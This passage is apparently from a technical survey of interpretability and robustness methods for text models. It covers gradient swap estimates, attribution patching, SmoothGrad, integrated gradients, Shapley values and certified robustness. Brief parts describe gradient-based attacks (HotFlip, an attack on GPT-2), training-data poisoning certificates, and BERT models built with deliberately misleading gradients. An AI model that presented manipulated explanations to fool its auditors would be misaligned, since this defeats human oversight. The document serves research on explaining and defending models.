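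A stricter guarantee would keep the exact wording of the output from changing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides this for changes to the training data rather than to the prompt. Its method trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each token. The certificate for the first L tokens is the smallest of the L individual certificates, so a single close vote can make it useless. All the models also have to finish voting on one token before starting the next. The paper describes the hardware cost of using 500 parts as too high for real-time answers.

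Smoothing over prompts could use the same procedure, with noisy copies of the prompt in place of separately trained models. Each token would then need its own confidence bound. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 bounds is wrong could be as high as 10%.

### When few edits change the meaning

Some single edits to "The film was good." should reverse its label, so an accurate classifier can't be certified robust to even one edit of that sentence. Longer reviews contain more evidence, so their sentiment is more likely to stay the same after any single edit.

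The number of edits that should leave a label unchanged also depends on the task. Film reviews and spam messages in the CERT-ED experiments have almost the same average length, and the noise deleted 90% of the words from both. The median certified distance was 2 for film reviews and 6 for spam. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to single words such as "not", which may also explain why smoothing reduced accuracy most on film reviews.

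A paraphrase can preserve the meaning while changing far more than six words, which is more than any edit-distance certificate in these experiments covers. SAFER's certificate covers replacements throughout the text, but only if every new word is on its list and the sentence structure stays the same. Chen and colleagues propose measuring distance by meaning and adding less noise to important words. But an attacker's edits could then change the noise as well as the text, and Chen and colleagues consider finding tight certificates for such noise that are practical to compute an open problem.

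## How well does a gradient predict the effect of replacing a token?

A certificate covers every change in a set at once, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of one particular change. Computing the gradient takes just one forward and one backward pass through the network, and many gradient explanations rely on such estimates. These estimates are accurate for tiny changes but can be inaccurate for a token swap, which is a large change.

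### A swap as a step between two embeddings

Replacing a token moves its embedding from e_old to e_new. Putting δ = e_new − e_old into the linear approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ gives the estimated effect of the swap:

∇f(e_old) · (e_new − e_old)

In the earlier examples, "good" has the embedding (2, −1), and the gradient of the "positive" logit at that point is (0.3, 0.4). "Fine" is at (1, −1) and "great" is at (2, 0). Replacing "good" with "fine" changes the embedding by (−1, 0), so the logit should fall by about 0.3. Replacing it with "great" changes the embedding by (0, 1), so the logit should rise by about 0.4. Gradient times input is the same calculation with the zero vector as the replacement and the sign reversed.

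*HotFlip* (2017) used this estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. It represents each character by a vector x with a 1 at the character's index and 0 elsewhere. Replacing a character changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is ∂J/∂x_new − ∂J/∂x_old. The embedding is the embedding matrix times x, so ∂J/∂x_v = e_v · ∇J for every vocabulary entry v, and the difference equals (e_new − e_old) · ∇J, the same estimate as before.

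*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all possible swaps in a text. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the alternative is a separate forward pass for each swap. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, "The film was good." would need about 1.3 million passes.

### How large the error can be

Taylor's theorem gives the exact difference between the actual effect and the estimate:

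½ δᵀ H(ξ) δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. The point ξ lies on the line between the two embeddings. If the curvature along that line is at most β in every direction, the error is at most ½β‖δ‖², so halving the step δ halves the estimate and quarters this bound.

A one-dimensional function shows how the estimate can get the sign wrong. Let f(x) = x − 2x², with one token at 0 and another at 1. The slope at 0 is 1. A step from 0 to 0.01 changes f by 0.0098, close to the estimate of 0.01. Replacing the token at 0 with the token at 1 changes f by −1, but the estimate is +1, and the sign is wrong for a step from 0 to any x above 0.5. The second derivative is −4 everywhere, so the error for the replacement is ½ · (−4) · 1² = −2, which is the difference between the actual change and the estimate.

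In a real embedding space, swaps are mostly perpendicular to the gradient. For embeddings of length r, a typical swap has length 1.4r by the earlier calculation, with at most about 0.07r of it along the gradient. The gradient's estimate of the change in f is therefore at most about 0.07r‖∇f‖, while the bound on the error is ½β(1.4r)², or roughly βr². The bound exceeds the largest estimate if the gradient can change by more than 7% of its length over a distance r. The bound assumes the worst curvature in the direction of the swap, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the size of the step doesn't guarantee this.

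On the paths between two tokens that Marro and colleagues tested, a linear estimate made at the steepest point would, on average, predict a change about six times as large as the full range of the answer's probability. An estimate made on a flat stretch would predict almost no change.

### Two models can agree on every text and have different gradients

A model's outputs on text do not determine its gradients. To see why, let p₁, …, p_m be distinct points in embedding space, and choose any vector gᵢ for each of them. Define

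h(x) = Σᵢ [gᵢ · (x − pᵢ)] · Πₖ≠ᵢ (‖x − pₖ‖² / ‖pᵢ − pₖ‖²)

At a point pⱼ, every term of the sum with i ≠ j contains the factor ‖x − pⱼ‖², whose value and gradient are both zero there. The remaining term is gⱼ · (x − pⱼ) times a product that equals 1 at pⱼ, so its value is zero and its gradient is gⱼ. Adding h to a model f therefore leaves the output at each pⱼ unchanged but adds gⱼ to the gradient there. Since we can choose each gⱼ freely, we can give the new model any gradient we like at each of these points.

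A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible input texts. We can take all texts of one length, let each pᵢ be the embeddings of a whole text, and repeat this for every length. The argument needs only that no two tokens share an embedding. The function h is a polynomial, so it is smooth and even analytic, like the output of a transformer.

For a two-token example of this construction, suppose "good" is at 0, "bad" is at 1, and the score for "positive" is f(x) = 1 − x. Replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the score by 1, and the gradient predicts this exactly. Now add 3x(x − 1)², which is zero at both tokens and so leaves their scores unchanged. The slope at "good" becomes −1 + 3 = 2, so the gradient now predicts that the same replacement raises the score by 2.

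Testing on text therefore cannot establish what a model's gradients are, or show that they describe its behaviour on text. Ordinary training doesn't determine the gradients either, because its loss depends only on the model's outputs for real texts. Training on perturbed embeddings does constrain the function near each text, but only within the radius of the perturbations.

The argument doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. The degree of the polynomial h grows with the number of possible texts, and we have no reason to think that gradient descent would produce anything like h. The orderly answers to mixtures of apples and bananas suggest that trained models are much more regular between tokens. But people can produce the mismatch on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built BERT classifiers that had misleading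 gradients but matched the original models' predictions 98% to 99% of the time.

### Saturated attention

Researchers apply the same estimate to vectors inside the model. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one internal vector with the value it has for "City: Beijing, Country:". If the probability of "Spain" drops, that vector mattered. Each vector needs its own run, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

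Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, replaces all these runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. If n is the internal vector and L is the measure of the output, the estimated effect is

(n_new − n_old) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. When n is a token's embedding, this is the swap estimate.

The estimate can miss important vectors because attention saturates. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, and a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose attention is split between two positions, and the second has a score of 0. The table compares the actual change in the first position's weight with the linear estimate.

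| Score before | Score after | Actual change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 5 | +0.49 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −5 | −0.99 | −0.07 |

In the last row, the model's attention weight on one position falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the estimate captures only a fifteenth of the change. In the second row, the estimate is too large and predicts a weight above 1, which is impossible. Overestimates do less harm than underestimates, because a researcher can test the top-ranked vectors by real patching and discard those with little effect, but won't test an important vector whose tiny estimate keeps it out of the top ranks.

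Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure due to cancellation. A vector can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

### The corrections in AtP\*

The improved method, AtP\*, makes one change for each failure. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. In the last row of the table, it would multiply the true change of −0.99 by the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

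To handle cancellation between direct and indirect effects, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer carries the indirect effect of −9.9 in the example, blocking the gradient through that layer leaves the direct effect of +10, so the average is no longer close to zero. With L layers, this takes L backward passes, or about half as many if the method reuses intermediate results.

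Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, measuring how much computation each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching outperformed all the alternatives that didn't use gradients. On attention components in the largest model, recomputing the attention weights gave most of the further improvement. Blocking layers helped find three important neurons that the plain method had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank must have a different cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

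Cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many pairs. The experiments also tested only rankings, so they show that the estimates are good at finding important components, but not how close each estimate is to the true effect.

Normalization adds an error that is easy to calculate for token swaps. If the normalization divides a vector by its length, and the embeddings a and b are perpendicular and both have length r, then replacing a with b changes the true output from a/r to b/r. The derivative at a maps any step to the part of it perpendicular to a, divided by r. For the step b − a, that part is b. The linear estimate of the new output is therefore (a + b)/r, which adds the new token's contribution without removing the old one's.

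Nanda recommends treating the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. In this example, the estimated change becomes (b − a)/r, which is exactly right. Since different tokens' embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the correction looks well suited to token swaps. But in a whole transformer, the running vector also bypasses each normalization, so the example doesn't give the error there. Kramár and colleagues left experiments with this variant to future work.

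### Estimates and measured effects

Later work has compared linear estimates with the effects of real interventions in larger models. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to shorten a model's written reasoning by removing the tokens that matter least to its answer. It defines a token's necessity as the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when the token's internal vectors are set to zero. It estimates this drop using the dot product of each vector with its gradient, which is gradient times input applied to internal vectors.

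The estimate was tested by multiplying one token's vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 1 − ε. If the model were linear, this would remove a fraction ε of the estimated effect. The median effect matched this prediction to within about 10%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only eight solutions to school mathematics problems, and only the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest effects. A median can also be accurate when individual estimates are wrong, if they are too high about as often as too low. The test also left each vector's direction unchanged, whereas replacing a token gives an embedding almost perpendicular to the original.

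Rankings matched less well. Zhao and colleagues compared the tokens ranked highest by the estimate with those ranked highest by the exact intervention, both for the original measure and for sufficiency, the gain in the answer's log-probability when a token's vector replaces the one at the final position of a prompt without the reasoning.

| Measure | Agreement on top 30% | Agreement on top 50% |
|---|---|---|
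| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The estimates get about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement for necessity, and slightly more than halfway for sufficiency. Measuring sufficiency is more like swapping a token, because it replaces one vector with another instead of shrinking it.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship for plain token gradients. They replaced the contributions of context tokens to a prediction with those from a reference run and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. The rank correlation between the gradient scores and these effects was 0.41 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B. About 35% of the tokens ranked in the top ten had almost no effect. A plain gradient score doesn't take the replacement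 into account, so it should predict the effect less well than an estimate made for a particular swap.

The gradient-based attack by Chan and colleagues comes closest to a test on real token swaps. With 30% of the tokens replaced, picking the best of 50 tokens shortlisted by gradient raised the smallest GPT-2's loss above its loss with random tokens. Using only the gradient's first choice produced about 16% of that increase. The control tried a single random token at each position, so we can't tell how much of the attack's success came from the gradient's ranking and how much from trying 50 tokens.

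The swap estimate can be useful even when it is inaccurate. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply it to a reward model that scores each step of a solution to a problem. They estimate how much replacing each token with a padding token would change the score, and use the results to divide the step's reward among its tokens. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks to 53.8%, compared with 50.6% when every token in a step got the same reward.

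Two of Wu and colleagues' results are what one would expect if the estimates were rough. A version that used the sign of each estimate as well as its size reached only 52.6% accuracy. The choice of replacement also mattered, with 51.4% for the zero vector and 50.3% for the end-of-turn token. Wu and colleagues also offer other explanations, such as an imbalance between positive and negative rewards. They judged the estimates by the trained model's accuracy and did not compare them with the effects of actual replacements.

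### Adding curvature

If the error comes from curvature, measuring the curvature might correct it. HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, adds second derivatives to an attribution for language models. Its score for a token is

M · (0.5 · S + 0.5 · K)

where M is the token's share of the attention flowing to the position of the prediction, S measures curvature, and K measures how much the distribution over next tokens changes when the method masks the token. To compute S, the method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of ones and minus ones in the token's own coordinates and adds up the absolute values of the result.

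The gradient's prediction for a swap omits the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, which can be positive or negative and depends on the replacement. S can't stand in for this term, because it is never negative and is the same for every replacement. For example, the curvature of f(x) = x − 2x² has size 4 at every point, but a step from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 and a step from 0 to −1 lowers it by 3. Neither change can be worked out from the size of the curvature alone. A researcher could compute the true second-order term, but would need a separate product with the Hessian for every swap.

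Even the true second-order term may do little to correct for saturation, because the curvature also vanishes where a function is flat. When an attention score falls from 5 to −5, adding this term moves the estimated change in attention weight from −0.07 to −0.39, but the actual change is −0.99. When the score falls from 10 to −10, the weight drops by almost 1, but the estimated drop is only 0.01 even with both terms. Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). Its gradient and all its second derivatives are zero at (0, 0), although a step to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1.

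HETA nevertheless agrees much better with interventions than plain gradients do. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.78 for GPT-J and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B. Much of this agreement could come from K, which is itself the measured effect of an intervention. A separate test removed one component of HETA at a time and scored the resulting token rankings in two ways. One score came from swapping internal vectors to place the evidence for an answer in an unrelated context, then counting how often at least one of the five top-ranked tokens belonged to that evidence. The other came from deleting tokens in order of importance. The test's figures are averages over four models.

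| Version | Evidence in top five | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86% | 0.63 |
| Without curvature | 77% | 0.53 |
| Without masking | 73% | 0.49 |
| Without attention flow | 70% | 0.45 |
| Best other method | 68% | 0.44 |

Curvature helps, but it contributes the least of the three components, and the method outperforms its competitors even without it. Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients cut the running time on GPT-J from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 examples but worsened a deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52.

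The size of HETA's advantage depends heavily on the test. On one measure of how the output shifts when important tokens are perturbed, it scored 10.3 with GPT-J, while no other method exceeded 2.05. On a standard deletion test with the same model and data, it scored 0.60 and the next-best method scored 0.59. The reported variation between runs could be larger than that difference. Pramanik and colleagues also report scores between 4.25 and 5.10 on their own measure, which by definition cannot exceed 1.

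The masking component requires a forward pass for each token, or 512 passes for a text of 512 tokens. That is far fewer than testing every possible replacement would require, but it loses much of the computational advantage of using a gradient.

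## Does averaging gradients give better explanations of text models?

A single gradient describes a model at one point, so it can miss a token whose effect has saturated, or reflect a slope that holds only over a tiny distance. Averaging gradients over many points can reduce both problems. In small text classifiers, averaging along a path to a mask token identifies influential words much better than a single gradient does, but a single gradient often does just as well in larger language models.

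### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred function

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + σzₖ)

Each zₖ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)] be the average output over noisy copies, which is f blurred by Gaussian noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so as n grows, SmoothGrad approaches ∇f_σ(x), the gradient of the blurred function rather than of f. Gaussian certificates also rely on this blurred function.

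For example, f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of the line y = x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Blurring multiplies the sine term by e^(−(100σ)²/2), which is about 0.000004 for σ = 0.05, so the slope of the blurred function is almost exactly 1 everywhere.

If f is a probability, blurring also limits how steep it can be. We can write f_σ(x) as an integral of f against a Gaussian density centred at x, and differentiate the density instead of f. This gives

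∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz) · z] / σ

The slope in the direction of a unit vector u is E[f(x + σz) · t] / σ, where t = u · z is a standard normal number. Since f lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when f is 1 wherever t is positive and 0 elsewhere. The average of t over its positive values, counting the rest as zero, is 1/√(2π), so

‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ

A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary reaches this bound at the boundary. The bound doesn't apply to logits, which have no fixed range.

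### Noisy photographs and noisy sentences

Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see. The gradient at a single pixel varied sharply along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. They recommend adding noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement from averaging over more than 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows which pixels the network used.

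A cleaner map can also be less faithful to the network. In the sine example, blurring removes a real feature of the function, and a network may rely on such details. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore treat SmoothGrad as the explanation of a smooth substitute for the network, and call the discrepancy between the two the explanation gap. They also trained networks with a blurred ReLU, which makes the network itself smoother and its plain gradients less grainy.

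Even with images, some noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the resulting error by the probability of leaving that range, which reached 12.6% in its experiment. With text, the probability that a noisy embedding matches any token's embedding is zero.

If an embedding has length 1 and 4,096 coordinates with a bell-shaped distribution, its coordinates span a range of about 0.11. The recommended noise, 10% to 20% of that range, would move the embedding by 0.7 to 1.5, about as far as replacing the token with a neighbour would. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions and is small in any one of them, so at the lower noise level the bound still allows the blurred probability to rise by up to 35 per unit of distance. At that rate, it could go from 0 to 1 within 3% of the embedding's length.

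The formula for ∇f_σ contains only the model's outputs at noisy points, almost all of which lie far from the original embeddings. If we changed the model's output in a tiny ball around every real text, SmoothGrad would barely change. It describes how the model responds on average to vectors that no text produces, which helps explain the model's behavior on real text only if it responds to those vectors much as it does to the original tokens.

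Another method, NoiseGrad, adds noise to the model's weights rather than to the input. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses it alongside SmoothGrad. With NoiseGrad, the input remains a real text, but the explanation describes an average over many slightly different models.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x. The score of coordinate i is

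IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A token's score is usually the sum of its coordinates' scores. All the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property is called completeness, and it guards against saturation. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which is the full change in output.

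Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the tokens. Suppose two tokens have one coordinate each and the score is x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so gradient times input gives each token 1, for a total of 2, although the score is 1. On the straight path from (0, 0), the gradient at (α, α) is (α, α), which averages to (½, ½), so each token gets ½ and the total matches the score. If we instead changed x₁ first and then x₂, the first token would get 0 and the second would get 1, which also satisfies completeness.

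Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

The baseline matters as much as the path. In the same example, the score at (−1, −1) is also 1. With that baseline, the gradients along the path cancel and both tokens get 0. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, which is a valid input with nothing in it. For text, they use the zero vector, which is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings.

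In models with normalization, a zero baseline can make the integral hard to compute. Suppose a layer divides a 4,096-coordinate embedding of length 1 by its RMS size, with the usual constant of 10⁻⁶ added to the mean square. Shrinking the embedding hardly affects the result until it is very short, so 84% of the change occurs in the first tenth of the path from zero. A sum over 20 equally spaced points recovers only 61% of the change, and a sum over five points recovers 11%. The shortfall may be smaller in a whole transformer. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. Usually, 20 to 300 steps are enough.

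### Bending the path, or changing one word at a time

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. Starting from a word's embedding, their method does the following:

1. It looks among the word's nearest neighbours for an anchor, a word that already lies nearly between the current point and the baseline.
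2. It keeps every coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current point and the baseline, and replaces the others with the current point's coordinates, moved slightly towards the baseline.
3. It uses the result as the next point on the path and repeats the search from the anchor.

Suppose "good" is at (2, −1), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the anchor is at (1, −2). The anchor's first coordinate, 1, lies between 2 and 0, so it stays. Its second, −2, does not lie between −1 and 0, so with ten steps it becomes −0.9, one-tenth of the way from −1 to 0. The next point is therefore (1, −0.9).

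When embeddings have thousands of coordinates, most of the coordinates of such a point do not come from the anchor. A coordinate of an unrelated embedding has the right sign about half the time and a small enough size about half the time, so the method would replace roughly three quarters of the coordinates. For DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell only from 0.344 to 0.229 on SST-2, a set of film review sentences.

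*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) addresses a different problem. Integrated gradients moves all the words towards the baseline together, so the context is lost along with the word being explained. The method, SIG, moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. It also uses the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token, because models like BERT learn in training to treat a mask as a missing word, whereas the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word.

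The table shows the average drop in predicted probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. A larger drop is better if the scores are meant to find the words the model depends on. The padding results come from Sanyal and Ren and the mask results from Enguehard, so comparisons are safest within each pair or triple.

| Reviews and model | Padding, straight | Padding, bent | Mask, straight | Mask, bent | Mask, one word at a time |
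|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.182 | 0.319 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.441 | 0.186 | 0.404 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.107 | 0.221 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 |
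| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

Bending the path helped DistilBERT and BERT but not RoBERTa when the baseline was padding. For BERT, gradient times input or another simple method beat Sanyal and Ren's method on all three sets of reviews when the test kept only the top-scoring words, although they report that their method won on every measure in eight of the nine settings. The straight path beat the bent one in all nine settings when the baseline was a mask, so passing near real words seems to matter less than starting from a sensible baseline. In Enguehard's experiments, gradient times input scored only 0.04 to 0.14 on the measure in the table, so averaging made a large difference to these classifiers.

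SIG beat the straight path in seven of nine settings, but it has a simpler equivalent. By completeness, the scores of a word's coordinates add up to f(x) minus the output with that word masked. Two forward passes give this difference exactly, without gradients. If the integrals are accurate, SIG therefore ranks words the same way as occlusion, which masks each word in turn. Enguehard did not include occlusion in the comparison. For N words, occlusion needs N + 1 forward passes, while SIG needs N separate integrals and took about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews.

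More accurate integration barely improved ordinary integrated gradients either. When Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on SST-2, the error in the total fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the probability drop rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

### Borrowing gradients from similar texts

One can also average gradients over real texts, as Zhang and colleagues do in their method, LAFA. In their example, the gradient for a computer's product description gives the amount of memory too low a score. The gradients for descriptions of similar computers may give it a high score.

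LAFA first runs the text through part of the model and finds other texts in the data with similar internal vectors. It then computes gradient scores for the tokens of all these texts. Finally, it adds to each token's own score a weighted average of the neighbours' scores, in which tokens with similar embeddings count most:

score(w) = m(w) + λ · (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ · k(w, wᵢⱼ)

Here m(w) is the token's own gradient score, M is the number of neighbouring texts, Tᵢ is the length of text i, mᵢⱼ is the score of its j-th token wᵢⱼ, k measures the similarity of two embeddings, and λ sets the weight given to the neighbouring texts.

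Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with human labels. In NYT10 and WebNLG, where BERT identifies relations such as a person's birthplace, the labels mark the names involved. For these two datasets, the table gives the AUC, the probability that a token in a name scores higher than a token outside one. SST-2 and the larger SST contain sentences from film reviews. For these, the table gives the correlation between DistilBERT's attributions and people's ratings of how strongly each word expresses sentiment.

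| Method | NYT10 | WebNLG | SST-2 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.441 | 0.430 |
| Gradient times input | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.456 | 0.448 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.948 | 0.663 | 0.468 | 0.454 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.960 | 0.664 | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 | 0.494 | 0.481 |

SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on all four datasets and the plain gradient on three, so adding noise in embedding space can help explain text models. LAFA beat the next-best method by only about 0.01 on three datasets and did slightly worse than SmoothGrad on NYT10. On the two sentiment datasets, LAFA uses neighbours to smooth SmoothGrad's scores, so the neighbours added only 0.01, and the researchers had chosen LAFA's settings using 100 of the test sentences.

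The LAFA paper argues that borrowing scores from neighbouring texts keeps the explanation faithful because the model was trained on those texts. But a model can rely on a word in one text and ignore it in another. If "good" matters in most reviews but has no effect in this one, LAFA still gives it credit. Comparing LAFA's scores with labels for which words ought to matter can't reveal this mistake.

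### Measuring the output under bounded noise

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to embeddings but measures the output instead of its gradient. It draws a random noise vector and finds, for each token, the largest factor by which it can scale the vector and add it to that token's embedding without changing the model's predicted next token. It then scales the noise by the smallest of these factors, adds it to each token in turn, and scores the token by how far the probability of the original prediction falls. The search takes ten steps per token, and the method uses ten noise vectors.

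Noiser's score for a token, averaged over many noise vectors, is f(x) − f_σ(x), where the blur affects only that token. Noiser therefore measures how much blurring changes the output, while SmoothGrad measures the slope after blurring. If the output were linear in the token's embedding, the average score would be zero no matter how steep the slope was, because the effects of noise in opposite directions would cancel.

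The researchers tested Noiser on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used prompts that ask for a fact from the Known dataset and openings of Wikipedia articles from WikiBio. They scored each method's faithfulness relative to random attributions, which score 0. For Known, they also gave a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, the half of each prompt's words with the highest attribution scores and asked it to guess the answer.

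| Method | Faithfulness, Known | Faithfulness, WikiBio | Answers the judge recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.58 | 45% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 1.78 | 20% |
| SIG | 0.26 | 2.55 | 18% |

Noiser had by far the highest faithfulness scores, but the measure randomly erases parts of embeddings, which resembles what Noiser does. On the judge's test, which uses real words, simple occlusion did better. SIG and occlusion would rank tokens identically if they used the same replacement token and SIG computed its integrals exactly and summed them over coordinates, so their different results must come from how the experiment implemented them.

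The size of the noise mattered a lot. Noiser's average on Known fell to 1.09 without any scaling. Scaling the noise to a typical length of 1 gave an average of 1.72 and did better than the search on both Gemma models, so a fixed size can replace most of the search.

### Averaging over subsets of tokens

To blur a function of text without leaving token space, we can mask tokens at random. Suppose we keep each token with probability p and average the output over all the resulting texts. If we raise the probability of keeping token i slightly, the average output changes at the rate

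E[f(S with i) − f(S without i)]

where S is a random subset of the other tokens. As with SmoothGrad, an average of individual effects equals the slope of a blurred function, but here each effect comes from adding a whole token. With p = 1, nothing else is masked and the formula gives occlusion. Averaging it over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added.

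A sentiment model might output 1 for "good" alone, −1 for "not good", and 0 for "not" alone or an empty text. For "not good", occlusion gives "good" a score of −1 and "not" a score of −2, which add up to −3 although the output is −1. In the Shapley calculation, "good" adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes after "not", so its average is 0. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes after "good", so its average is −1. These averages add up to −1, which matches the output.

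The difficulty is the amount of computation. Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, so in practice people sample random orders. Each order takes about one forward pass per token, so 100 orders for a text of 512 tokens take about 51,200 passes. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), whose *INTERPRETO* software offers ten attribution methods for language models, say attribution usually takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations.

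Masked texts can also be unlike anything the model has seen. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts Shapley values, but they don't favor either integrated gradients or Shapley values on principle. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output because x₁ is always the smaller, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

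### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation avoids averaging by changing how it passes scores back through the network. It starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. If a neuron's value of 3 is the sum of 2 from one input and 1 from another, the first input receives two thirds of the neuron's relevance and the second receives one third. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the relevance passes through an activation function unchanged.

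Relevance propagation counters saturation. The function tanh(x) is nearly flat at x = 3, where its value is 0.995 and its slope is 0.01. Gradient times input gives a score of 0.03, while relevance propagation passes back the full 0.995. We can get the same result with gradient times input if we replace the slope of each activation function g with the ratio g(x)/x. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of AttnLRP, a 2024 version of relevance propagation for transformers, and computes all the scores in one backward pass. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, so the change matters only for other activation functions.

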